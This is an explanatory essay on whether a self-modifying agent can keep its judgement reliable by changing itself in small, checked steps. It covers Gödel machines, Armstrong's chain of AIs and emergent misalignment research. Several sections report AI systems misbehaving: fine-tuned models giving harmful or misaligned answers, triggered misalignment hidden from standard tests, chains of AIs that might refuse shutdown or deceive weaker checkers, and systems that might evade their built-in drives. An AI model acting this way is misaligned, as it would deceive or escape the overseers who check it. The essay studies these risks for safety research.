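# Upgrading a mind in small checked steps so that its judgement stays reliable

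## An agent that must judge changes to its own judgement

An agent is anything that takes in information, forms judgements and acts on them in pursuit of goals. People are agents, and so are computer programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Most of what an agent learns changes its beliefs but not how it thinks. Sometimes, though, an agent changes how it thinks. For example, it may change how much evidence it needs before it makes up its mind, or which of two conflicting sources it trusts. An upgrade is a change of this kind that the agent makes to think better.

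People upgrade themselves slowly through study and habit, and crudely through drugs or surgery. The philosopher Peter Suber pointed out in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002) that a program able to read and edit its own source code can make changes with perfect precision and still know very little about which ones would have the effects it wants. He thought it likely that machines would be able to edit themselves precisely long before they understood how to do so safely. A program could probably work out how to enlarge its own memory, but it would have a harder time finding the lines of code that would make its jokes funnier. Suber considered trial and error on one's own code about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery.

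Before an agent adopts an upgrade, it needs a way to decide whether the change is an improvement. Its checker is the set of faculties, tests and standards it uses to decide. A person's checker includes memory, reasoning and a sense of what counts as a good result. A program's checker might consist of a set of test problems, the code that scores the answers and a rule that turns scores into a decision. Much of the checker is usually part of the agent's own thinking, so an upgrade can alter the faculties that have to judge it.

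Suppose that an agent settles questions of fact from written records and witness reports, and sides with the records when the two conflict. It comes to think that witnesses deserve more weight, and starts siding with them instead. To confirm that the revision was a good one, it reviews 100 old cases. The records and the witnesses agree in 70 of these. In the other 30, the agent has to work out what really happened before it can mark either method right or wrong, and it does this by siding with the witnesses. The new method therefore scores 100 and the old one 70. If the agent had done the same review before the revision, the scores would have been reversed. Either method scores 100 when the agent uses it to decide what really happened, so the scores are no evidence about which method is better.

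Philosophers call this pattern epistemic circularity. It means defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) gives the example of sense perception. Someone could collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs, find that 97% of them were true and infer that perception is reliable, but they would have to use perception to find out which ones were true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells another example, from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne wants to know whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each time she reads the gauge, she believes that the tank holds what it shows and notes that gauge and tank agree. After many readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but she would have found the same perfect agreement with a broken gauge, because she had no other evidence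 of how much fuel was in the tank.

Alston did not think that this kind of circularity ruins an argument by itself. If perception is in fact reliable, and if coming from a reliable source is enough to justify a belief, then the premises of the track-record argument are justified and can support its conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he conceded that one can defend crystal-ball gazing in the same way. The concession matters more than the defence for an agent that has just revised itself, because a circular review passes bad revisions as well as good ones and so can't help the agent tell them apart.

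The agent is still better placed than Alston's perceiver in one respect, because a single revised faculty is seldom what Alston called a basic source. A source is basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must draw on the source itself. If photographs turned up for the 30 disputed cases, and the agent read them by methods that the revision had not touched, the review would give it some independent evidence about the revision. The circularity gets worse as more of the checking relies on the part that changed.

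### What an upgrade can damage

A botched upgrade can damage an agent's competence, its goals, or its ability to notice damage, and Suber gives examples of all three. A machine might lose its vision, or its capacity to analyse risks and set priorities. It might try to make itself less narcissistic and more considerate, but end up wanting to advance its own ends at other people's expense. An error might also leave the machine too ignorant to understand what had gone wrong, or unable to undo it.

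Competence, goals and the checker overlap. Reasoning is a competence and also part of the checker. Goals supply some of the standards by which an agent judges results, so an agent whose goals have changed may notice the change and be content with it. Damage to the checker is still worth treating separately because it has different consequences. An agent that becomes slower at arithmetic while its tests still work will see its scores drop and can go back to the earlier version. An agent with a damaged checker may see no drop, and it goes on to approve further changes that a sound checker would have stopped. Losses of competence or shifts in goals that would have lasted a day can then become permanent. Keeping an agent's judgement reliable through many upgrades therefore depends mainly on protecting its ability to notice damage.

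### Copies, outsiders and proofs

An obvious precaution is to try the upgrade on a copy. This removes the simplest form of the circularity, because the old checker examines the new version before it takes over. Suber imagines an original, Hal 1.0, and a modified copy, Hal 1.1, each of which wants to erase the other. A memory test will probably settle the dispute if the upgrade was meant to enlarge Hal's memory. But if it was meant to improve Hal's judgement, disagreement between the two doesn't show that the upgrade failed, since a successful upgrade would also produce it. Somebody has to decide which Hal is right, and Hal 1.0 will tend to mark down whatever departs from Hal 1.0, just as the old method of weighing evidence scored its successor at 70.

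The original also cannot predict in detail what a smarter copy will do, because an agent that could would already be as smart as the copy. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The original can run the copy on a sample of problems, but it has to reason about the rest of the copy's behaviour in general terms.

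Bringing in an outsider helps when the outsider's mistakes differ from the agent's own, but it does not settle the question. Alston observed that getting someone else to look out of the window "hardly changes the logic of the situation", and that a camera does no better, because someone has to look at the photographs. If the agent needs a second source to check the first, it also needs something to check the second, and it will eventually have to return to a source it has already used. A fixed set of test problems has the same limitation, because someone chose the problems and someone must judge whether a higher score on them means better thinking.

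A proof looks more promising, since a simple mechanical procedure can check it line by line. But the agent must then trust the axioms and rules of inference of the formal system it uses. Suppose this system, S, is consistent and strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, S can prove the statement "if S proves A, then A is true" only for sentences A that S can already prove, so it cannot establish in general that what it proves is true.

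Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) illustrates this with a machine that may act only once it has verified some sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system S, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. The machine now knows that A is provable in S, but it cannot infer A from that. It has to check every line of the proof itself, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The difficulty is worse for a machine that wants to replace itself with a successor, because it cannot check the successor's future proofs before anyone has written them.

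Logicians have found partial solutions. Weaver adds to arithmetic a notion of being "assertible", which roughly means having a perfect rational justification, and obtains systems that prove all their own theorems assertible, but only by leaving out the general rule that whatever is assertible is true. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport consider agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem does not apply, and sketch conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One of their first theorems assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

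### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for an agent that demands proof before it changes itself comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who set it out in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is a theoretical construction, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment and may be quite poor at it. The other is a proof searcher. The machine also holds a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial program, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well things are going. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

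u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's present state, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at the present time t, and T is the end of the machine's life. E is the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

The proof searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine's code and an attempted proof that the rewrite is worth making. The machine runs the rewriting program only once it has proved a statement of this form:

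u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is and go on searching)

The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of continuing the search, includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that rewriting now is better also shows that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that it is better than waiting for an alternative. He gives a similar answer to the worry that a good first change might lead to destructive later ones. The utility of the first change already takes into account the later self-changes it leads to. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old.

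These guarantees hold relative to the axioms and utility function the machine started with. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, and a machine that relies on them may correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful. The circularity has moved into the starting assumptions. A later adaptation, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), makes the dependence on these assumptions explicit by supplying the axioms and utility function from outside, as data that the program can read but not alter.

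Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, however large they are. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove soon enough. Schmidhuber notes that limited rewrites will often be easier to prove useful than total ones. In his example, an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close can easily prove that it should leave now, and can work out the details of the route later.

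Proofs of this kind are very hard to obtain for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to data. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent built on a language model. A new tool, such as one that runs tests, may help the agent or confuse it, depending on the task and how the model was trained, and no one has axioms from which to derive the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave up proof and let their agent rewrite its own code, scoring each new version on programming problems. Over 80 rounds the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. The underlying language model did not change, nor did the procedure that stored versions and chose which to develop further. The experiment also rests on the assumption that an agent that scores better at programming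 is better at modifying itself. Wu, Yin and colleagues, who replace the proof with a statistical test in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), see no conflict in principle between proof and uncertainty, but they consider it hard to get an adequate model of the system together with the proof.

Language models have since made the second half of that task easier. Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), describes systems in which a language model proposes a change along with a proof, and a small trusted program, the gate, admits the change only if the proof is sound. Her example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The gate admitted a change that gave meaning to expressions that previously had none. It rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result, because no proof could show that the change left existing behaviour intact. An interpreter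 is exactly defined, so "intact" is too, but nobody has a comparable definition of good judgement for a learned system, and finding proofs faster does not provide one. Amin also lets the system modify the gate's own criteria, subject to another gate one level up, where the question of whom to trust arises again.

A more modest proposal lets the agent rely on faculties it cannot prove sound, as long as it isn't changing them. The agent should change only a small part of its thinking at a time, so that it can judge each change almost entirely with faculties the change doesn't affect. It should check each change this way before adopting it and moving on to the next.

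## The argument for small checked steps

The case for changing a little at a time and checking every change rests on four premises.

1. A small change leaves most of the checker as it was.
2. The unchanged part of the checker can detect a fault in the changed part.
3. The agent rejects or undoes any fault it detects before it takes the next step.
4. If every step is sound, so is the chain.

Together, premises 1 to 3 imply that each step the agent keeps is sound. Premise 4 extends this to a chain of any length. The reasoning resembles mathematical induction. If the starting version judges reliably, and every version that judges reliably approves only successors that also judge reliably, then every version in the chain judges reliably.

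### What each premise needs

In Premise 1, "small" must mean small in effect on judgement. Altered lines of code are easy to count but measure that effect only indirectly. The premise is most plausible for an agent whose faculties work fairly separately, so that changing one does not affect the others. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes changes that remain local from changes that affect later behaviour and later updates. It also separates a system's updater, which generates candidate changes, from its evaluator, which guides the choice among them. A sound evaluator can reject bad candidates from a faulty updater, but even a tiny edit to the evaluator can affect how the system treats every later candidate.

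Premise 2 holds only if the unchanged faculties can judge some of the same cases as the changed one. An agent with only one way of recognising faces can't use its arithmetic to detect that it has begun to confuse them. The unchanged faculties must also make different mistakes from the changed one, and the agent must try enough cases for a fault to show. Even an unchanged checker can be unreliable. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, describes a saved verifier, a component that decides whether an attempt at a task has succeeded. Of the later attempts that it passed, 91% had actually failed. The review recommends that no changeable component should both propose a change and judge it, and that a candidate should not be able to rewrite the test of its own success.

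Premise 3 holds only if the fault is found in time and a copy of the earlier version has been stored. The agent must also still want to go back, which it may not if the fault has altered its goals. Even a perfect restoration restores only the software. A robot that breaks a window while trying out an upgrade can reload its old program, but the window stays broken. The robotics review therefore calls for limits on trials before a system accepts any change.

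Going back can also be expensive. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier*, a 2026 forum post about the verification and validation of AI systems, points out that it may mean retraining a model from an earlier checkpoint, or saved version. Developers must first work out which checkpoint was the last good one, and a checkpoint marked "good" is only as reliable as the checks they ran when they saved it. So an agent that is bad at detecting faults will also be bad at undoing them.

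Premise 4 holds if a sound step is one that leaves the agent at least as good as before, by a single fixed standard. If version B is at least as good as version A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A, and the same goes for a chain of a thousand versions. The inference fails if each check tolerates a small loss, or if the standard changes along the way.

The chain also needs a competent starting point. *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) describes an early experiment, led by Eric Zelikman, in which a program that organised calls to a language model used that model to rewrite itself. The program improved with GPT-4, though by less each time, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

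### Replacing one faculty out of ten

An agent might have ten partly independent faculties for judging whether a plan will work. One compares the plan with past cases, another simulates it, another looks for contradictions in it, and so on. Each answers yes or no and is right 80% of the time. The agent wants to replace one, so it runs the new faculty on 200 plans and counts how often its answer matches the majority answer of the other nine.

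If the nine make their mistakes independently of one another, their majority is right about 98% of the time, far more often than any one of them. A new faculty that is right with probability p, and whose mistakes are also independent, will then match the majority with probability

0.98p + 0.02(1 − p)

The first term covers the plans on which both are right, and the second covers the plans on which both are wrong. If all nine rely on the same faulty memory and so make the same mistakes, their majority is no more accurate than a single faculty, and 0.98 and 0.02 become 0.80 and 0.20. The table gives the expected number of matches in each case.

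| How often the new faculty is right | Matches out of 200 if the nine err independently | Matches out of 200 if the nine make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (worse than the old one) | 119 | 112 |
| 80% (as good as the old one) | 158 | 136 |
| 90% (better than the old one) | 177 | 148 |

Chance typically moves these counts by five to seven. If the judges are independent, an agent that keeps the new faculty only if it scores at least 165 will almost always accept the better replacement and reject the worse one. The agent needs no proof that any of its faculties is sound, and no outside record of which plans worked.

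The right-hand column is only a little less favourable, but it assumes that the new faculty doesn't share the faulty memory. If it does, it makes the same mistakes as the nine and agrees with them on all 200 plans, although it is right about only 160. A better faculty, right about 180, would agree with them on only 148. The worse candidate scores higher on the check because agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the faculties would not all make the same mistakes. Real faculties fall somewhere between the two columns.

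Now suppose the agent replaces all ten faculties at once. The old ten can check each replacement before the switch, and if their errors are independent they will do it about as well as the nine did. But after the switch they are gone. If the replacements share a fault that the trial missed, such as a bias towards plans with quick results, they will agree with one another and the agent will not notice the fault. When the agent replaces only one faculty, the other nine remain and have more chances to catch a fault in everyday use. They also belong to both the old and new versions of the agent, so the two versions share judges that could settle a dispute between them, which Suber's two Hals did not have.

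An agent can go on to replace all ten faculties one at a time. At the second replacement, one of the nine faculties judging the new one is itself a replacement, and by the tenth all nine are. None of the original ten then remains, even though nine faculties already in place checked each replacement. Whether the final version judges as well as the first depends on premise 4.

### Neurath's ship

The best-known picture of this kind of piecemeal replacement comes from Otto Neurath, a philosopher in the Vienna Circle, which wanted to put philosophy on a scientific footing. His colleague Rudolf Carnap had tried to reconstruct knowledge from a base of immediate experience. Neurath replied that any such base could be revised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he held that when an observation report conflicts with a theory, scientists may decide to give up the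 report.

In 1932 he compared the people who do this work to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea because they can never take it apart in dry dock. In a 1921 version, he also wrote that when the sailors remove a beam they must replace it at once, and that the rest of the ship supports them meanwhile. The supporting timbers correspond to the unchanged part of the checker. Once the new beam is in place, the sailors can stand on it to inspect the timbers they stood on before, so in time they can examine every part of the ship, though never all of it at once.

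Neurath's image explains how someone can revise any belief without first finding a belief that is certain. It gives less support to the claim that a long series of repairs makes the ship better. Neurath warned that when scientists reduce imprecision in one place, it may return more strongly in another. Each local repair can succeed by its own measure without the ship as a whole improving.

Zovko and Renić (2024) also object to the image on literal grounds, arguing in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* that shipbuilders can replace planks only in a dock, because a ship that loses a plank at sea quickly sinks. Unlike a ship, a program can repair a copy of itself while the original keeps running, but the original must still judge the repair with its own faculties.

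### Armstrong's chain of AIs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed in a 2007 manuscript that a series of separate minds could do the checking. *Chaining God* (Armstrong 2008), a mailing-list message announcing the manuscript, described a chain of progressively less intelligent minds between a vastly superhuman AI and human beings. In this scheme, people can understand an AI slightly more advanced than themselves well enough to decide whether to trust it. That AI then vouches for a slightly more advanced one, and so on up the chain. The AI at the top works out the likely consequences of different moral systems, and humans decide whether those consequences are acceptable. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong presented the approach as incremental and as a way to replace the hard problem of making an AI friendly with the somewhat easier problem of trusting it.

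In Alex_Altair's early version of *AGI Chaining*, an online wiki entry, each AI stays at its own level after building its successor, so that it can keep talking to the minds below. Armstrong's chain therefore keeps its earlier links, whereas an agent that upgrades itself normally overwrites its earlier versions. The chain's steps are also small in a different sense from those of the ten-faculty agent, which changes only a small part of itself. A successor in Armstrong's chain might differ from its maker throughout, as long as the gap in ability is narrow enough for the maker to understand it.

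*AGI Chaining*, the later version of the entry by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists what Armstrong would do if a link failed. If any AI in the chain says that it or another AI in the chain is untrustworthy, the chain should collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch. It should do the same if it passes its integrity checks and then behaves badly. If the chain refuses to be shut down and can stop people from doing so, they can only negotiate. If it breaks without anyone noticing, humanity is probably doomed. Armstrong's plan for visible failures is clear, though severe, but it offers no remedy for a fault that the link below cannot see, which is the failure that premise 2 rules out.

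Armstrong admits the approach is slow and restrictive even when it works. Each AI can improve on its predecessor only as far as the predecessor can follow, supervision at every level slows development, and every restart has to begin with an AI simple enough for people to understand. The AI at the top of the chain may also have to wait for consent from the bottom before it acts. He thinks the result would probably fall well short of the best possible future, because the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. He called the method "political and imperfect", since the outcome depends on decisions people make along the way. Critics have added that the first link must be trustworthy, and that building a trustworthy chain may be harder than building one trustworthy system.

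### Tiny gaps in intelligence

A participant in an online discussion of AI alignment later put a similar idea into a formula. Let H be the level of human intelligence and d a very small gap. Then build a series of systems with intelligence

I(n) = H + n × d

Humans check system 1, system 1 checks system 2, and each system checks only the next one up. The hope is that the gap between each checker and the system it checks can be made small enough for every check to succeed.

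The proposal came with two doubts. First, engineers control intelligence only indirectly, through things like computing power. A small increase in computing power might produce a large jump in intelligence, so that no setting gives the gap they want. Second, the gap might have to be so small that nobody could afford to run all the systems.

A follow-up comment made the more basic objection that the scheme works only if checking is easier than deceiving. Less intelligent people usually find it hard to tell whether someone more intelligent is lying, unless they have more resources or can collect their own evidence. A chain of checks might therefore work only when smarter systems check simpler ones. Smaller gaps in intelligence between successive systems reduce the deceiver's advantage at each check, but they also require more checks, and the formula does not guarantee that the chance of being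 deceived at each one falls fast enough to compensate.

A critic of a related proposal, to let AI systems carry out alignment research in stages, said it sounded like having people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140, and expecting those at the bottom to be truly in charge. The proposal's defender accepted most of the comparison but replaced "controlling" with "creating". Each system might control its immediate successor for a time, but it had to trust that successor to build the next. The humans at the start would not be able to stop the systems at the end from misbehaving. They would have to rely on each system having passed its trustworthiness intact to the next, which amounts to relying on premise 4.

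### Many small additions

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) applies small steps to a single system. Steunebrink and his colleagues complain that researchers usually start with an agent and a proposed self-modification, then ask whether the agent can prove that the change is beneficial and safe. This leaves out where the proposal came from and how to build an agent able to evaluate it. They are also sceptical of proofs that rest on a fixed utility function, because the designers may have got the function wrong. Schmidhuber had earlier designed the Gödel machine, which depends on such proofs.

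Their alternative is a class of systems they call experience-based AI. Such a system consists of a great many "granules", tiny pieces that still have some internal structure, and it grows by adding more of them. In the workshop slides *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) says that each self-modification should be fine-grained and should add something without overwriting what is already there. It should also be tentative at first, rated over time, and reversible. The system adopts a modification without prior proof and judges it by later experience.

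The design supports premise 1 by making each addition tiny, and premise 3 by making each addition reversible. It relies on prediction to support premise 2. *About Understanding* (Thórisson et al., 2016) describes how this works in AERA, the proof-of-concept system. AERA builds small models of how events follow one another, uses them to predict events, and scores each model by the accuracy of its predictions. This gives it evidence that the ten-faculty agent lacked. When ten faculties share a mistake, their agreement doesn't reveal it, but a model that makes a false prediction will usually lose points even if the other models agree with it.

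In one of the team's experiments, an AERA agent learned from observation to take part in a conversation about recycling, including how to use words like "it" and "that" and when to take turns. It produced 73 utterances with four minor grammatical errors. The experiment shows that many small, separately scored pieces can add up to a complicated skill. It did not test whether the system's judgement would stay reliable through a long series of changes to how it judges.

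A system that checks modifications by experience has to act on each one before it knows whether it is any good. Steunebrink accepts this because he distrusts the alternative, which is proof. According to a Future of Life Institute profile of his project, he worries that relying on proofs made for carefully controlled environments places too much faith in the proof and too much responsibility on the designers. A good prediction score is also not enough, because a system can predict events well while pursuing bad goals. Steunebrink and his co-authors therefore give the system built-in drives that it cannot delete, though they concede that careful programming cannot stop it from getting round them, for example by altering its own hardware. They propose to test how well it understands and values those drives as it grows.

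Reversibility matters more once such systems leave the laboratory. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems that adapt with little or no human input. A bad change made in deployment can have effects that remain after the change is undone.

### Gradual change and invariants

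An invariant is a property that stays true while other things change. Michael Bukatin conjectures that a self-modifying system can maintain its invariants more easily if it changes gradually, especially if it can control how fast it phases in the most disruptive changes. He gives two reasons. A new version that differs only slightly from the present one is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage, so the present version can probably contain it until there is reason to trust it. It is also often easier to work out how a small change will affect a property than to analyse an arbitrary new system from scratch.

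Bukatin also suggests ways to gradually introduce a change that comes in one piece. A system made of many processes can run a new component on a slow clock and speed it up as confidence grows. A system with many running copies can install the component in a few of them first, and can leave some copies from older generations unchanged indefinitely. In a neural network, engineers can weaken a new component's output and then raise it little by little. These methods limit the damage while the agent collects evidence, which helps with premise 3 even when the change is too large for premise 1.

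He offers the conjecture as part of a sketch for future research, without a proof or an experiment to support it. He also expects that a system will satisfy most invariants only approximately and will have to refine the invariants as it goes. Under those conditions, each version can stay close to the one before it while later versions move away from the first.

### Locating and undoing a fault

Small steps have two advantages that do not depend on the premises about judgement. First, they make faults easier to locate. Suppose an agent has made 100 changes, saved a copy after each, and now fails a test that its original version passed. If the fault has persisted since it appeared, the agent can test the middle copy to find out which half of the chain the fault began in, then repeat the process on that half. Seven tests are enough to find the step at which the fault appeared, even if earlier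 changes contributed to it. If the agent had made all 100 changes at once, it would have only two versions to compare and 100 possible causes.

Small steps are also easier to undo. An agent that reverses the latest of 100 changes loses at most one improvement, while an agent that reverses a single large upgrade loses all of that upgrade's improvements. Undoing an old change is harder because later ones may rely on it, but the agent can return to the version just before the faulty change and lose only the improvements made since.

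Both advantages hold even if the agent judged badly when it approved the change. A fault may pass every check at the time, but if the agent kept its old versions, someone with a better test can trace it years later.

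## When a small edit is a large change in judgement

Whether a small change leaves most of the checker as it was, as premise 1 holds, depends on what "small" measures. There are at least four candidates:

- the amount of code, or the number of weights, that the edit alters
- the share of the agent's faculties that it touches
- the share of the agent's verdicts that it alters
- the number of other parts that depend on the altered one

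The agent with ten faculties for judging plans shows how a small edit can greatly change judgement. Suppose it approves a plan only if at least eight of the ten vote yes, and then lowers the threshold to five. The edit replaces one character of code and leaves all ten faculties alone, but every verdict depends on that threshold. If half of all plans would work, and each faculty is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the others, the edit reverses the verdict on about 17% of plans. The agent now approves 99% of the plans that would work, up from 68%. It also approves 3% of the plans that would fail, up from fewer than one in 10,000. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a failed plan does.

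The table compares this edit with two others.

| Edit | Code altered | Faculties altered | Verdicts altered | What depends on the altered part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the bar from eight votes to five | 1 character | None | About 17% | Every approval |
| Replace one faculty with a different one that is equally accurate | 2,000 lines | One of ten | About 5% | The vote count |
| Rewrite the memory search so that it finds the same records faster | 20,000 lines | None | None | All ten faculties |

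The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes judgement, since the shortest edit changes the most verdicts and the longest is harmless. The number of parts that depend on an edit indicates how far a mistake would spread, but not whether there is one. The share of verdicts altered comes closest to what premise 1 requires, but an agent can only estimate it from a sample of cases, and the sample must include the right kinds of verdict.

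Suppose the agent changes one digit in the pass mark for new faculties, lowering it from 165 matches out of 200 to 155. Its verdicts on plans stay exactly the same that day, so measuring the edit by comparing those verdicts would give a size of zero. But the edit has damaged the checker. A candidate that is right only 75% of the time, and so worse than the faculty it would replace, now has about a 15% chance of passing, up from about 0.3%.

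### Central and peripheral beliefs

W. V. Quine described a similar difference among beliefs in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He compared a person's beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street lies near the edge, because a walk down the street could overturn it and little else would have to change. Logic and mathematics lie near the centre. Giving up a law of logic would mean reworking beliefs on almost every subject, so people who are surprised by experience usually revise a belief nearer the edge. Quine thought the difference was one of degree and that no belief is immune to revision. He pointed out that some people had proposed dropping the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics.

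Centrality in this sense resembles the fourth measure and has little to do with length. The law of excluded middle and the rule that eight votes are enough are both central, though each fits on one line, while a directory of a million street addresses is peripheral.

A program can also change a central number instantly and leave everything that relied on the old value as it was. Quine's believer would find this difficult, because people usually revise a central belief under pressure from experience and adjust their other beliefs to fit. A program's designers may have accepted faculties that are wrong a fifth of the time because eight of them had to agree. If only five have to agree after an edit, nothing prompts the program to reconsider that choice.

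However, a fault near the centre has more chances to show. An agent that adopted bad arithmetic would soon run out of money, miss trains and misjudge distances. This supports premise 2, provided that the agent can recognise the failures without using the faulty part. An agent whose standard of evidence has dropped too low can't easily do that, because it will also accept too little evidence that the standard is fine.

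### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Engineers can often trace how the parts of an ordinary program depend on each other. They can't do this reliably for a language model with billions of weights, so they have to change the model and see what happens. They usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can have very broad effects. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw but did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Some of its answers praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.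 Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, put the reported rate of such answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The rate was 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that specialises in code.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither set produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone did not seem to be enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the results depended on whether the training examples implied a malicious assistant.

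Wang and colleagues produced the same effect without code, by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also produced the effect by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without giving it any examples to copy.

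These experiments are relevant to premise 1 but don't test the whole procedure, because human trainers chose the changes and the models had no chance to check them. They also measure what a model writes, which is only indirect evidence of how it judges. The evidence is strong, however, that an edit aimed at one subject sometimes has effects outside it.

Drake and Eberstadt varied the size of the edit while keeping the insecure code the same. They used low-rank adaptation, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a compact correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can move in, and rank 1 is the smallest possible. On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell as the edit grew:

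| Size of the edit | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights trained | About 0.3% |

Training all the weights moved the model's internal activity about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 edit did, yet caused almost no broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a rank-1 edit cannot store the habit of writing insecure code separately, so it instead strengthens a general tendency the model already has. Two smaller models in the same family did not show this pattern, and training every weight on bad medical advice still caused about 22% misalignment. But the result shows that the size of an edit does not limit how much behaviour can change.

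### Why a narrow change spreads

One explanation is that narrow training changes something that affects the model's behaviour broadly. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into about two million features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. One, which they labelled a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect. Artificially increasing it made the ordinary model's answers misaligned, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models made their answers less so. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with single features in four open models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web text about villains and domination. On this account, the model learned to imitate many characters during its original training, and a few thousand bad examples shift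 it towards a misaligned one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this. They measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the planned training data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the questions nearest the data drew the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. They also found that recasting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the effect by about half. They then extracted the supposed direction of misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. The second model got worse, which is hard to reconcile with the two models sharing a single direction of misalignment.

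If Li and colleagues are right, premise 1 survives in an altered form. The change is local on the model's own map of which questions resemble one another, which need not match the subjects people sort them into. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict where it would be misaligned afterwards. A checker with access to this map could concentrate its tests near the edit, but it would still miss some of the damage. Li and colleagues calculated their correlation from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so the answer to any single question is harder to predict.

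### Tests that miss the change

The share of altered verdicts is a good measure only if the test cases include those that the edit affects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a reasonable set of tests can fail badly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on ordinary helpful conversation mixed with insecure code, which made up only 20% of the data. Both models looked almost unchanged on the standard questions. When the same questions came with an instruction to format answers as Python strings, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

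In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. The researchers also retested the comparison set in which users had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. That set had looked harmless in 2025, but GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing materials for a class.

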